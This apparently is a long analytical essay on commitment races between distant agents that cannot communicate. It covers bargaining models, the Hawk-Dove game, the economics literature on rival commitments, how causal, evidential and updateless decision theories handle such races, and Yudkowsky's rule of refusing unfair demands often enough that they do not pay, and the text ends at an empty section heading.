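If no agents are fixed on an equal split, committing to 8 does better than staying flexible when more than 40 percent of agents are followers. If 20 percent are fixed on an equal split, more than 52 percent must be followers. Since the share of followers, *f*, cannot be larger than 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share fixed on an equal split, there can never be enough followers once *e* reaches 3/8. Above 3/8, committing does worse than staying flexible whatever the other agents do.

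Deterring larger claims requires more agents who insist on an equal split. To deter a claim of *d* units, their share of all agents must be at least (*d* − 5)/*d*, which is one sixth for a claim of 6, four ninths for 9 and one half for 10. If half of all agents insist on an equal split, no claim above 5 does better on average than claiming 5.

### Why a world of flexible agents is unstable

Suppose every agent is flexible, so every pair splits equally and each agent gets 5. If one agent then commits to 8, it meets only flexible agents, which act as followers, and it gets 8 every time. The more flexible agents there are, the stronger the temptation to commit.

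As more agents commit, they meet one another more often and get nothing. With *e* at zero, the advantage of committing disappears when 60 percent of agents are committed. Both kinds then earn 3.2 on average, and in 36 percent of pairings two committed agents meet and lose all ten units. Every agent would earn 5 if all were flexible, but no agent gains by becoming flexible alone.

The population might not stay there if agents could choose other claims. When 40 percent of agents are flexible, an agent that claims 9 earns 3.6 rather than 3.2. If all the committed agents raise their claims to 9, the equilibrium share of flexible agents falls to 20 percent, both agents get nothing in 64 percent of pairings, and the average payoff falls to 1.8.

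The model also favors followers by assuming that any two of them split equally. Two agents that each wait to predict the other may have trouble settling on anything. If followers average only 4 units when they meet one another, committing to 8 is better than following when more than a third of agents are followers.

Agents fixed on an equal split protect everyone else from the hardliners, but they earn 2*h* less than followers do, because they get nothing against a hardliner, where a follower would get 2. If there are no hardliners, the two kinds earn the same, so payoffs alone don't keep *e* above 3/8. Followers could gradually become more common in a peaceful population until hard claims were advantageous again.

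### Hawks, doves and the equal split

Without the agents fixed on an equal split, the model is the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to study fights over food or territory. Two animals meet over a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove retreats from a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C* to injury. If *C* is greater than *V*, the share of hawks settles at *V*/*C*. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the model changes none of the comparisons and gives *V* = 6 and *C* = 10, so the share of hawks settles at 60 percent.

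In commitment races, as in Hawk–Dove, fewer agents commit when clashes do more damage. If two committed agents each lost 5 units in a clash instead of getting nothing, 70 percent of agents would be flexible in equilibrium, only 9 percent of pairings would end in a clash, and the average payoff would rise to 4.1. This is some comfort if a clash between powerful agents would mean war, provided that they expect the damage and take it into account when choosing whether to commit.

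*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) reports a more hopeful result from an evolutionary model with similar assumptions. In the model, "obstinate" agents make the same demand of everyone, "sophisticated" agents adapt to the opponent they expect, and agents can recognise one another's strategies. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

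A likely reason for the difference is that the hardliners in the three-type model always leave 2 units for a follower. If they claimed all 10, a follower would get nothing by giving in and would have no advantage over an agent that insisted on 5. Ellingsen's result is also sensitive to uncertainty. In noisy settings, flexible behaviour appears in equilibrium. Some bargains then fail because "flexibility attracts greediness", as Ellingsen wrote in an earlier version of the paper, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1995). Distant agents are unlikely to know exactly how large the pie is, since its size depends on what each could do for the other.

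### Economic models of rival commitments

Biologists model strategies as products of natural selection. Economists who study rival commitments usually assume instead that both bargainers are rational and understand the game, and they still find that bargains can fail.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first paper to turn Schelling's ideas on commitment into a formal model. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each chooses whether to stick to its own or accept the other's offer. Backing down lowers a bargainer's utility. Neither knows by how much when it makes its demand, and afterwards each learns only its own loss. Both may therefore make a large demand, each hoping that it alone will turn out to be unable to back down.

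Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, worked through a simplified version. With probability *q*, a bargainer is stuck, meaning it would lose more than the whole pie is worth by backing down. Otherwise it can back down without loss. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both demand a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.4, both demand 7 of the ten units, talks fail 16 percent of the time, and each earns 4.2 on average. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure, because a bargainer that raises its demand is more likely to win by being the only one stuck, with probability *q*(1 − *q*), than to lose everything because both are stuck, with probability *q*².

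In *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), bargainers can buy irrevocable commitments at a low but positive price. Either one side commits and takes the whole surplus, or, in the only symmetric equilibrium, they very probably fail to agree. The three-type model behaves the same way when hardliners claim all ten units and pay a tenth of a unit to commit. If no agents insist on an equal split, 2 percent of agents are flexible and 98 percent are committed in equilibrium, and 96 percent of pairings end without agreement.

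Ellingsen and Miettinen published a further version in 2008 in which attempts to commit can fail. As Dutta describes it, both bargainers demand everything, and chance decides whether each must stick to its demand or back down. If the other side's commitment holds, a bargainer gets nothing whether or not it has committed, but if the other side's commitment fails, the bargainer does better having committed. So each has a reason to try to commit, and neither gets anything if both succeed.

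*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper in the same line of work, notes that incompatible commitments may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt to commit only before negotiations and cannot be certain of succeeding. Agents without contact are even worse off, since no negotiations follow.

Rival commitments do not always end badly. In another model in his thesis, Dutta assumes that both sides know the cost of backing down and that it rises with the size of the concession. A greedy demand can then backfire by making it harder for the other side to concede. Suppose a bargainer that gives in loses one unit for each unit of overlap between the two demands. If A demands 8 of the ten units, B can demand 5, which makes the overlap 3. Accepting A's offer would leave B with 2 minus 3, so B sticks to its demand. A gives in because it still gets 5 minus 3. B ends up with 5, and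 A would have done better with a smaller demand.

With those costs, no stable agreement gives either side more than two thirds of the pie. If the cost is ten units for each unit of overlap, the limit falls to about 52 percent. Stronger commitment brings the sides closer to an equal split in this model, but in the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen it can prevent agreement.

Uncertainty about the cost of backing down does not always cause disagreement either. Dutta also studied a case in which both sides face the same cost, which can be anything from zero to more than the value of the whole pie. If each side gets a very slightly noisy estimate of the cost after making its demand, and neither randomises its demand, they always agree. The side with the larger demand backs down, so each wants to demand less than the other.

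In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) likewise found that an equal split is the only equilibrium of a model in which each player chooses how tough to be and extra toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. If one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

Adding more parties can make commitment more destructive. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal below a certain share. Some equilibrium always wastes part of the surplus if an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas every equilibrium is efficient if a majority can decide. In acausal trade among many agents, a scheme that works only if all of them take part likewise gives each a reason to hold out.

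### What changes without contact

The models with more hopeful results often depend on events that cannot happen between distant agents. Dutta's greedy bargainer gives in because it sees the other side's demand and can still respond. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014), commitments wear off at random, and two sides with incompatible demands agree as soon as one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. But if two distant agents have each fixed a policy based on a wrong prediction, neither will learn that the policies clash, and there is no later round to correct the mistake.

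An agent that nobody can observe also has no reputation to protect or exploit. Among people, reputation usually restrains bullying, though economists have modelled bargainers who gain by pretending to be stubborn until the other side gives way. Other agents can predict an unobserved agent's policy, but if they predict it well, they will also see through any pretence.

People often need feedback to use simultaneous commitments effectively. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of players divide 12 euros. In one version, both players could first commit simultaneously to a minimum share. One player, the proposer, then made an offer, which the other, the responder, accepted or rejected. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Under the usual assumptions of self-interest and a little uncertainty, the proposer should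 not have committed and the responder should have demanded 10 euros. Instead, both tended to commit to an equal split.

In late rounds, the players lost almost no money, although the same bargaining without commitments still wasted a good deal. But like Poulsen and Roos's players, these players had many practice rounds and an obvious equal split, and distant agents may have neither.

Without feedback, an agent also has to guess *f*, *e* and *h*, and its guess may be badly wrong. Suppose that *e* is zero and an agent estimates the share of followers at 50 percent when the true figure is 30 percent. It expects to earn 4 by committing and 3.5 by staying flexible, so it commits. It actually earns 2.4, but would have earned 2.9 by staying flexible. An animal population would correct such mistakes, since hawks would leave fewer offspring whenever there were too many of them, but no such process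 pushes the shares towards a balance among distant agents.

Even great uncertainty about the shares is not in itself a reason to hold back. If an agent thinks followers are equally likely to make up 20 or 80 percent of the population, its average estimate is 50 percent, which is enough to favour committing when *e* is zero. A cautious agent may still hold back, because a flexible agent always gets at least 2 units while a committed one may get nothing. For example, if an agent values its winnings by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, it should commit only if it expects more than about 70 percent of others to be followers.

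Acting on these guesses may also make them wrong. If all the agents reason from the same evidence and conclude that half of them are followers, all will commit to 8 and there will be no followers. If they conclude that 30 percent are followers, all will stay flexible, and an agent that committed would get 8 from every one of them. An estimate can be correct only if it leaves the agents indifferent between committing and staying flexible, or if their beliefs and values differ enough that they make different choices.

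## How does the answer depend on the agent's decision theory?

An agent that decides to commit learns something about every other agent that reasons as it does. Decision theories differ on whether the agent should act on that information, so the choice of theory affects whether an acausal race can start.

### Causal decision theory and the timing of predictions

In the earlier example, A wants gardens, B wants libraries, and each agent's region is better suited to what the other wants. Nothing A does with its region can change what B does with its own, so under CDT, A should fill its region with gardens, whatever it thinks B has predicted. A has no reason to offer B half of its region, hold out for better terms, or give in to a threat, because none of these would cause B to act differently. If every distant agent followed CDT, there would be no acausal trade and no acausal commitment race.

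The demand game is less clear-cut, because each agent's payoff depends on both claims. Suppose A knows that B is a follower that has already made its prediction. If A expects to claim $5, it believes B has claimed $5 too, so claiming $8 would bring nothing. If A expects to claim $8, it believes B has claimed only $2, so $8 is the best claim. Either expectation makes the matching claim A's best choice, and CDT gives A no reason to switch from one to the other. As in Bagwell's model, the split depends on what everyone expected beforehand. The exception is an agent that suspects it is the simulation B is running, since its choice would then cause B's prediction.

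CDT agents treat predictors they can still affect differently from those they can't. Suppose A will face Newcomb's problem twice, and the two problems are identical except that one predictor scanned A's code yesterday and the other will scan it tomorrow. A can rewrite its code tonight. If A turns itself into an agent that takes only the closed box, it causes tomorrow's predictor to fill that box, which raises A's average winnings from that predictor from $11,000 to $990,000. The rewrite has no effect on what yesterday's predictor did. So A should write a successor that takes one box from tomorrow's predictor and both boxes from yesterday's. Writers on decision theory call this successor "son-of-CDT".

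A CDT agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself quickly if others are going to examine it, because the longer it waits, the more predictors will scan the old version. It also treats its rivals' commitments as independent of its own. In the three-type model with no agents fixed on an equal split, it commits whenever it thinks more than 40 percent of agents are followers, even if its rival runs the same program and is making the same calculation. This makes CDT agents very vulnerable to ordinary commitment races. But if B is so far away that light from A will never reach it, A's rewrite can't affect B's prediction however late B makes it, so A is in the same position as if B had already scanned its code.

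Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of behaviour counts against CDT. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses two puzzles from Arif Ahmed's work in which CDT appears to violate attractive principles of rationality over time. The usual argument for taking both boxes relies on the rule that one should not choose an act one knows is worse than an identifiable alternative. Ahmed argued that whatever supports this rule for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices.

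### Evidential decision theory and the one-in-six threshold

Under EDT, A should ask how likely B is to commit if A commits, and how likely if A does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* notes that EDT can still recommend cooperation if the players think their decisions are sufficiently correlated. Correlation discourages hard claims in the same way, because an agent's commitment to claim $8 is evidence that its opponent is committing to the same claim.

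The three-type model can show how much correlation it takes. Suppose that 60 percent of agents are followers, 40 percent are committed to 8 of the ten units, and none insist on an equal split. Without any correlation, committing earns 4.8 on average and staying flexible earns 3.8. Now suppose that with probability *c* the other agent mirrors one's own choice, and otherwise it behaves like a random member of the population. Two committed agents get nothing and two flexible agents get 5 each, so committing is better when

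4.8(1 − *c*) > 3.8(1 − *c*) + 5*c*, which simplifies to *c* < 1/6.

When *c* is exactly one sixth, both choices earn 4. The number *c* is also the difference an agent's choice makes to the probability that the other agent commits. At the threshold, that probability is 50 percent if the agent commits and 33 percent if it does not.

| Followers among agents that do not mirror | Advantage of committing without mirroring | Committing pays only if *c* is below |
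|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1/11 (9%) |
| 60% | 1 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 80% | 2 | 2/7 (29%) |
| 100% | 3 | 3/8 (38%) |

Even if every agent that doesn't mirror it would give way, a claim of 8 is no better than claiming an equal split once the chance of mirroring reaches three eighths. The same share of agents insisting on an equal split would also deter the claim, because an opponent that mirrors a hard claim is as bad for the claimant as one that refuses to yield.

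An EDT agent can still have reason to bind itself. If A has already worked out that B is committed to $8, refusing would only be evidence that A gets nothing, so A takes $2. An EDT agent can foresee this and may want to commit before it learns too much. The correlation between the agents' choices is a reason not to commit to $8, but it doesn't count against committing to $5, since two claims of $5 are compatible.

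### How much correlation is plausible?

A *c* of one sixth could mean that one agent in six reasons exactly as A does, or that one in three is linked to A half as closely. *c* is close to 1 for copies of the same program, but nobody has measured it for agents with different origins and goals.

There are reasons to expect some correlation even then. The demand game is the same problem whether an agent wants gardens or libraries, and both kinds of agent may have found the same theory of bargaining. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that some of the many people and similarly reasoning aliens who may exist in future will probably approach Newcomb-like problems as the reader does. They call the number of such agents, and the strength of the correlation, "a thorny empirical matter". Their example uses a link of 1 percent, which is enough for their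 argument but far too weak to deter a commitment in the model above.

An agent also learns less about others from its own choice the more it already knows. Suppose A has studied how minds develop and concluded that 40 percent of agents commit early. If it then commits, it adds one example to a large body of evidence, and its estimate may hardly move. Similarly, if A notices before deciding that it is inclined to commit, the inclination may be evidence about similar agents, but acting on it may add nothing.

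It is unclear whether hasty agents would be more or less correlated than careful ones. The first ten steps of reasoning about Chicken look much the same for any agent, so agents that stop early may all stop for the same reason. Agents that reason for a thousand steps may reach different answers or the same one. If an agent thinks for longer to find out which, it gives up the option of stopping early.

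### Updatelessness as many commitments at once

*The Commitment Races problem* likened going updateless to making many commitments at once, and *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* develops a similar idea. In its example, a stranded traveller meets a driver who will take him to the city only if the driver predicts that he will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller would be richer if he walked away, but he pays because he has made one "great commitment" to do whatever he would have wanted to commit to in advance. This commitment applies even if he had never thought of this driver beforehand.

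Counterfactual mugging is a harder test. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an updateless agent pays, but an agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps its $100 because it knows that paying will bring no reward.

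Suppose A and B are bargaining over $10, and A knows that B has committed to claiming $8. Refusing the remaining $2 costs A money now, but a policy of refusing may have deterred other agents from making such claims. An updateless agent weighs this loss against those gains using the probabilities it started with, which can make it hard to exploit. But if those probabilities imply that agents who give in to such claims are common, it can also end up committed to claiming $8 itself.

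### How long to think before fixing a policy

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the agent calculates the digit first, it learns which side of the bet it is on and may no longer want to pay. So it should fix its policy before doing the calculation, but if it fixes its policy before doing any mathematics, it may choose very badly.

Dai ran into this difficulty in UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a while and then modifies itself. Kokotajlo had this theory in mind when he suggested postponing thoughts about hostile agents. Demski described an updateless agent as trying to move first in every game while also wanting to understand in detail how everyone else will react. If two such agents meet, each tries to decide before the other, which means deciding with as little information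 as possible.

To illustrate what the agent has to balance, suppose its policy earns $5 if it is compatible with the other agent's policy and nothing if it is not. While thinking, the agent may happen to discover a firm demand by the other agent, in which case it settles for $2.

| Time spent thinking | Chance its policy is compatible | Chance it has met a hard claim | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
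| A day | 50% | 0% | $2.50 |
| A year | 90% | 10% | $4.25 |
| A century | 95% | 60% | $3.10 |

With these figures, the agent should think for about a year. But it needs the figures before it starts, and finding them is part of the thinking it is trying to limit. If it wrongly believes that hard claims are very common, it will stop thinking after a day and never discover the mistake.

### Soto's argument that the problem moves into the prior

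Some people expect superintelligent agents to avoid commitment races by being updateless. Martín Soto argued against this in 2024, saying that whether updateless agents avoid a race depends on which priors they happen to have, meaning the probabilities they hold before learning anything further. If two updateless agents start out believing that most opponents will give way, both will adopt an aggressive policy and stick to it when they clash.

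Soto's argument concerns how far an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. If A's policy is to look at B's claim and respond as well as it can, A avoids a clash but gives B a reason to claim more. A policy of ignoring B's claim prevents B from exploiting A but may lead to a needless conflict. No rule resolves this tradeoff for every prior. An agent can't escape it by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Others can still influence the agent if that decision depends on everything it has learned, and otherwise the agent is relying on its prior again.

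A trapped prior is one that keeps an agent from ever acting on the evidence that would correct it. An agent that overestimates the share of followers, as in the earlier example, commits to 8 and earns less than it would by staying flexible. It can recover if it keeps updating and discovers the mistake in time, but if it fixed its policy at the start, it will stay committed to 8 even after discovering the mistake.

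Soto also questioned the assumption that greater intelligence will be enough to avoid commitment races. He compared bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves, rather than against a human, which does. Cleverer agents find better ways to cooperate, but also to take a little more for themselves. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness, or be able to coordinate from the start without falling into commitment races.

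Soto was less sure which kind of agent would survive competition. An aggressive updateless agent bets heavily on its prior, like a gambler who stakes everything on favourable odds and is eventually ruined. But flexible agents may lose most of their resources to bullies. He also acknowledged that most thinking may be safe in practice, and that agents may realise this before doing anything rash.

### Should an updateless agent fear information?

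Soto's picture of agents that are afraid to learn did not match the understanding of updatelessness held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised a related theory called timeless decision theory. In his view, an updateless agent responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. Knowing that B has committed to $8 doesn't force A to accept $2. Agents that always yield to what they learn have reason to avoid learning, and updatelessness was meant to prevent that.

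Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said that his talk of fear was partly a caricature. But he argued that the agent must still decide in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns, and that agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies. This seems right. Yudkowsky's reply addresses the worry that knowledge itself is harmful, but it doesn't show that separate agents will choose compatible responses to the same knowledge. For those responses, Yudkowsky proposes that agents refuse unfair demands just often enough that making such demands doesn't benefit the agent making them.

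One critic of Soto's argument doubted that updateless agents could race at all. Each agent is a fixed program, the critic argued, so running it only reveals a decision that was already determined, and neither agent decides first, however fast it runs. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result while it is still reasoning. If an agent thinks its opponent is probably simulating it and will choose the best response to what the simulated agent does, it has a reason to settle on aggression before considering anything else.

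Another critic proposed that agents should take account of everything they calculate but remain updateless about what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but they would lose money in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi. The critic thought such cases would be rare. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that an agent following this rule could still meet others that had bound themselves before doing the calculations. For example, A would again be a follower if it calculated that B is committed to $8 and treated the result as settled.

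### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent might instead keep the commitment but allow itself to correct the prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, developed this idea for agents that have failed to think of some possibility, rather than judged it unlikely. Agents that commit early are especially likely to have such gaps. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores a possibility it discovers later, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

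In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a perfect predictor, which moves first but knows how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it drives straight, and −10 if they crash. She resolves always to drive straight, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve.

Then the predictor drives straight at her. Alice realises that some predictors may be "crazy", meaning that they drive straight whatever she does. If a fraction *p* of predictors are crazy, a policy of always driving straight is worth −10*p*, and swerving when the predictor drives straight is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if she now thinks she should have put *p* above one tenth from the start. For example, she swerves if she would have given the two types equal odds, but drives on if she would have put crazy predictors at one in twenty.

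The same reasoning applies to the demand game. Suppose some opponents claim $8 whatever A does, while the rest claim $8 if they predict that A will yield and $5 if they don't. Yielding always earns A $2. If a share *p* of opponents are unconditional, insisting on $5 earns 5(1 − *p*) on average, so A should yield only if *p* is above 60 percent. A narrow consequentialist would yield whenever it met a claim of $8.

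An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal predictor that foresees Alice's change of mind can drive straight on purpose to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues showed that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation and also follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They prefer following that policy, even if it allows some exploitation. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value as judged with its present, improved awareness, since it does what it would have chosen at the outset with that awareness.

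Alice can become aware of crazy predictors only by thinking of them, because distant agents can't surprise her by driving at her. A predictor that expects her to think of them can exploit this without prompting her. Her protection depends on the prior she reconstructs, and open-mindedness doesn't determine what that prior should be. Soto therefore thinks the proposal works within the trade-off he described and doesn't remove it, though he notes that others disagree.

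*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) gives another reason to revise priors. Agents need broad priors in order to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior includes some very strange worlds. Suppose an agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward agents for not being updateless. Under UDT, the agent may then refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth for the sake of rewards from lizards that don't exist. Similarly, an updateless agent that once took some bizarre threatener seriously might keep making concessions to it forever.

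Demski also imagined a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100, citing the same coin toss. An agent that follows UDT pays every time. By the hundredth week, many people would feel they were wasting money on a world that never existed. One remedy is for the agent to eventually update on each fact it learns. Another, which Demski credits to Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor, is to treat the possible worlds in the prior as parties to a bargain, which limits how much the agent must give up in the other worlds for the sake of any one. Demski called this sketch "hand-wavy" and left the details as an open problem.

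*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also argues that people don't know which prior they would endorse, so they should keep revising it as they find out. In a comment on the piece, the team behind open-minded updatelessness says it had also allowed for revision through philosophical reflection as well as new awareness. Allowing both makes early mistakes easier to correct, but the more easily reflection can change an agent's policy, the less an opponent has to fear from that policy.

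### Is there a decision theory that avoids the race?

Dai doubted that anyone knew how to solve the problem even in principle. He had worked on it on and off since 2009 and thought that he and others had got stuck in about the same place. He didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one particular game into a general theory, and he called commitment races "a fundamental challenge to decision theory". He also thought it plausible that there is no better answer than for everyone to try to win by being as clever as they can, perhaps with some trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he too saw a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve, and that he had only described some properties a solution should have.

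Kokotajlo agreed in part. He thought there might be no simple rule like CDT, EDT or UDT that does well among many different agents that can learn about one another and modify themselves. He thought many ordinary people might do better in such a world than the best simple rule. He took this as a reason to look at other kinds of decision-making, such as that of an idealised wise person with good tools, or of an EDT agent constrained not to let others exploit it. The constraint could include a classifier that checks each plan for signs of exploitation.

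A critic pointed out that the constraint deters only opponents that respond to it. If an opponent has already bound itself by the same reasoning, the two clash. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent can be harmed even if it can't be exploited, but he was more hopeful than Dai about the overall result. He thought few agents would start out as narrow consequentialists, because evolution and culture tend to give agents defences against bullying. Dai found the human record less reassuring, because people often give in to threats and governments often negotiate with terrorists.

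Neither of them has shown that a good general theory is impossible. They disagree mainly about how much it matters that nobody has one. Agents may bargain well without a theory if most of them have robust habits that give others nothing to gain from bullying them, but if they rely on a theory to work out whom they can safely bully, its flaws could be harmful.

### What if the agent is unsure which theory is right?

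An agent could also be uncertain which decision theory is true and weigh the stakes under each. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent should then usually act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and a closed box holds ten doses if a 99 percent reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Taking both boxes saves one more life according to CDT, while taking only the closed box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation according to EDT.

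Suppose the agent gives EDT only a 1 percent chance of being right. If it weighs the stakes by these probabilities, it should take both boxes, since 99 percent of 1 life is more than 1 percent of 8.8 lives. But if other agents face similar problems and tend to choose as it does, its choice is also evidence about how many lives they save. Each such agent raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. With 1,025 other agents, each only 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if this agent does, the weighted stakes are about equal.

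The argument depends on hedging between decision theories. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the far future that reveals the correct theory. Not buying it seems reckless when lives are at stake, yet on either theory the agent would do better to act on that theory at once and save the $5. They admit that hedging leads to a regress, since an agent can also be uncertain about how to hedge, which they leave unsolved.

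The Wager multiplies the stakes under EDT but does not by itself favour committing or waiting. With 60 percent followers and 40 percent hardliners, committing changes an agent's expected payoff by 1 − 6*c* units per encounter. If *c* is 10 percent, the agent gains 0.4 units per encounter by committing, and if *c* is 30 percent, it loses 0.8. Adding a billion more encounters increases the total gain or loss but doesn't turn one into the other.

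The agent's values matter too. An agent that counts every agent's payoff equally has no reason to commit to claiming 8 of the ten units. Against a follower, the claim only moves units from one agent to another, and a clash destroys all ten. If the agent's decisions are correlated with those of others, it has even more reason to stay flexible, because its decision to commit is evidence of clashes elsewhere.

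Many agents would have narrower concerns. Suppose A cares about gardens everywhere, and there are many distant bargains, each between an agent that wants gardens and one that wants libraries. A's decision to commit is evidence that other garden-lovers commit, which is good for gardens, but it may also be evidence that library-lovers commit. In the 60/40 population, a one-point rise in the probability that library-lovers commit hurts gardens five times as much as the same rise among garden-lovers helps them. Committing is therefore good news about these distant bargains only if it raises the probability that garden-lovers commit by more than five times as much as it raises the probability for library-lovers. That might be true if agents reason very differently depending on what they want, but it is unlikely if they decide based on the structure of the bargain, which is the same for both sides.

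Suppose A also faces a nearby rival that will read its code, so the two theories conflict. A is 90 percent confident in CDT, under which committing gains 1 unit. For the nearby rival, *c* is 30 percent, so committing loses 0.8 units under EDT. On this encounter alone, A should commit. But if A's choice shifts every distant garden-lover and library-lover by 1 percentage point, each distant pair adds 0.04 units to the loss under EDT, and A should stay flexible once there are more than 205 such pairs. If A's choice were evidence only about other garden-lovers, each pair would instead add 0.01 units in favour of committing.

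MacAskill and colleagues say their argument also favours other theories that take account of non-causal correlations. It is less useful for choosing between EDT and an updateless theory, which disagree about what A should do once it has worked out that B is committed to $8. Under EDT, A should take the $2, but under an updateless theory it may have to refuse. Both choices have larger consequences if there are a vast number of similar agents, because all of them lose $2 if they refuse, and all of them may face more such demands if their policy is to accept.

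## Would refusing unfair demands end the race?

An agent that foresees a claim of $8 can accept the remaining $2 with a probability low enough to make the claim unprofitable, instead of always accepting or always refusing. Yudkowsky proposed this in reply to Kokotajlo. If someone demands $6 of the $10 when $5 would be fair, and both sides get nothing if he refuses, he would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The demander then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for $5.

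The odds of refusal depend only on the size of the demand, so the demander gains nothing by committing earlier. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose $5 is a fair share and one agent demands *x* dollars, where *x* is more than 5. If the other agent accepts with probability *p*, the demander gets *px* dollars on average, which is less than $5 when *p* is below 5/*x*. The table shows the averages when *p* is exactly 5/*x*. An agent following the rule accepts slightly less often, so that demanding more than $5 always yields a little less on average than demanding a fair share.

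| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander gets | Refuser gets | Both lose in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A demand for $6 wastes one sixth of the money on average. The agent that refuses bears the whole loss relative to a fair split, but it loses much less relative to always accepting, which would have given it only $4.

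Yudkowsky also described the rule in a work of fiction where children divide twelve sweets. A child who is offered five accepts with a probability slightly below six sevenths. The refusals are meant only to ensure that nobody gains by exaggerating what they think they deserve. They are not retaliation, because the other child may have made an honest mistake about what was fair.

Mikhail Samin's forum post *How to give in to threats (without incentivizing them)* applies the rule to threats and ultimatums in general. One reader suggested a neater version, where an agent accepts a given share of the money with a probability equal to that share. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best offer, but the agent refuses far more often. An offer of $4 succeeds 40 percent of the time under the reader's rule and 83 percent under Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's acceptance rate is the highest possible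 without rewarding an unfair demand.

If a refusal also hurts the demander, the refuser can give in more often. Suppose the demander loses *c* dollars when refused. It then averages *px* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is below $5 as long as *p* is less than (5 + *c*)/(*x* + *c*). With a demand for $8 and a loss of $5, the limit rises from 62.5 to about 77 percent. In the Chicken game described earlier, each driver loses 1,000 in a crash and gains only 1 by winning. If a fair arrangement is worth 0 to each, a driver facing an opponent without a steering wheel can swerve 99.9 percent of the time and still leave the opponent with no gain. When an agent has no idea what a threatener stands to gain or lose, Samin recommends not giving in at all.

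### Refusing a rock

Refusing a rock with an ultimatum may punish an agent's decision to become that rock, even though only the rock remains and its demand will never change. The refuser doesn't need to know each rock's history. If unfair bargainers often disguised themselves as rocks, other agents would come to suspect all rocks and refuse them more often, until the disguise no longer benefited the bargainers.

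A reader of Samin's post objected that a driver would swerve to avoid a rolling boulder or a charging animal. An agent therefore has a reason to make itself look like a boulder. Samin replied that a driver should swerve if the boulder would have rolled down the hill anyway, but not if someone sent it because drivers swerve. Similarly, a tenant should pay rent to a landlord who would evict him simply to let the flat to someone else. Another commenter raised the case of a company whose complaints staff have no authority to offer anything, but there the company is still the one bargaining.

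A distant agent can't find out whether an opponent would have made the same demand regardless of the agent's policy, so it has to work with probabilities. In an earlier example, some opponents claimed $8 whatever the agent did, and the rest claimed $8 only if they expected it to yield. Flat refusal beat yielding as long as the first group made up less than 60 percent of opponents. Yudkowsky's rule earns $1.25 from the first group and $5 from the second, so it beats yielding as long as the first group makes up less than 80 percent. The rule is therefore a safer policy than flat refusal, but it is still a mistake if nearly all hard bargainers would claim $8 whatever the agent did.

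### Rivals that do not respond

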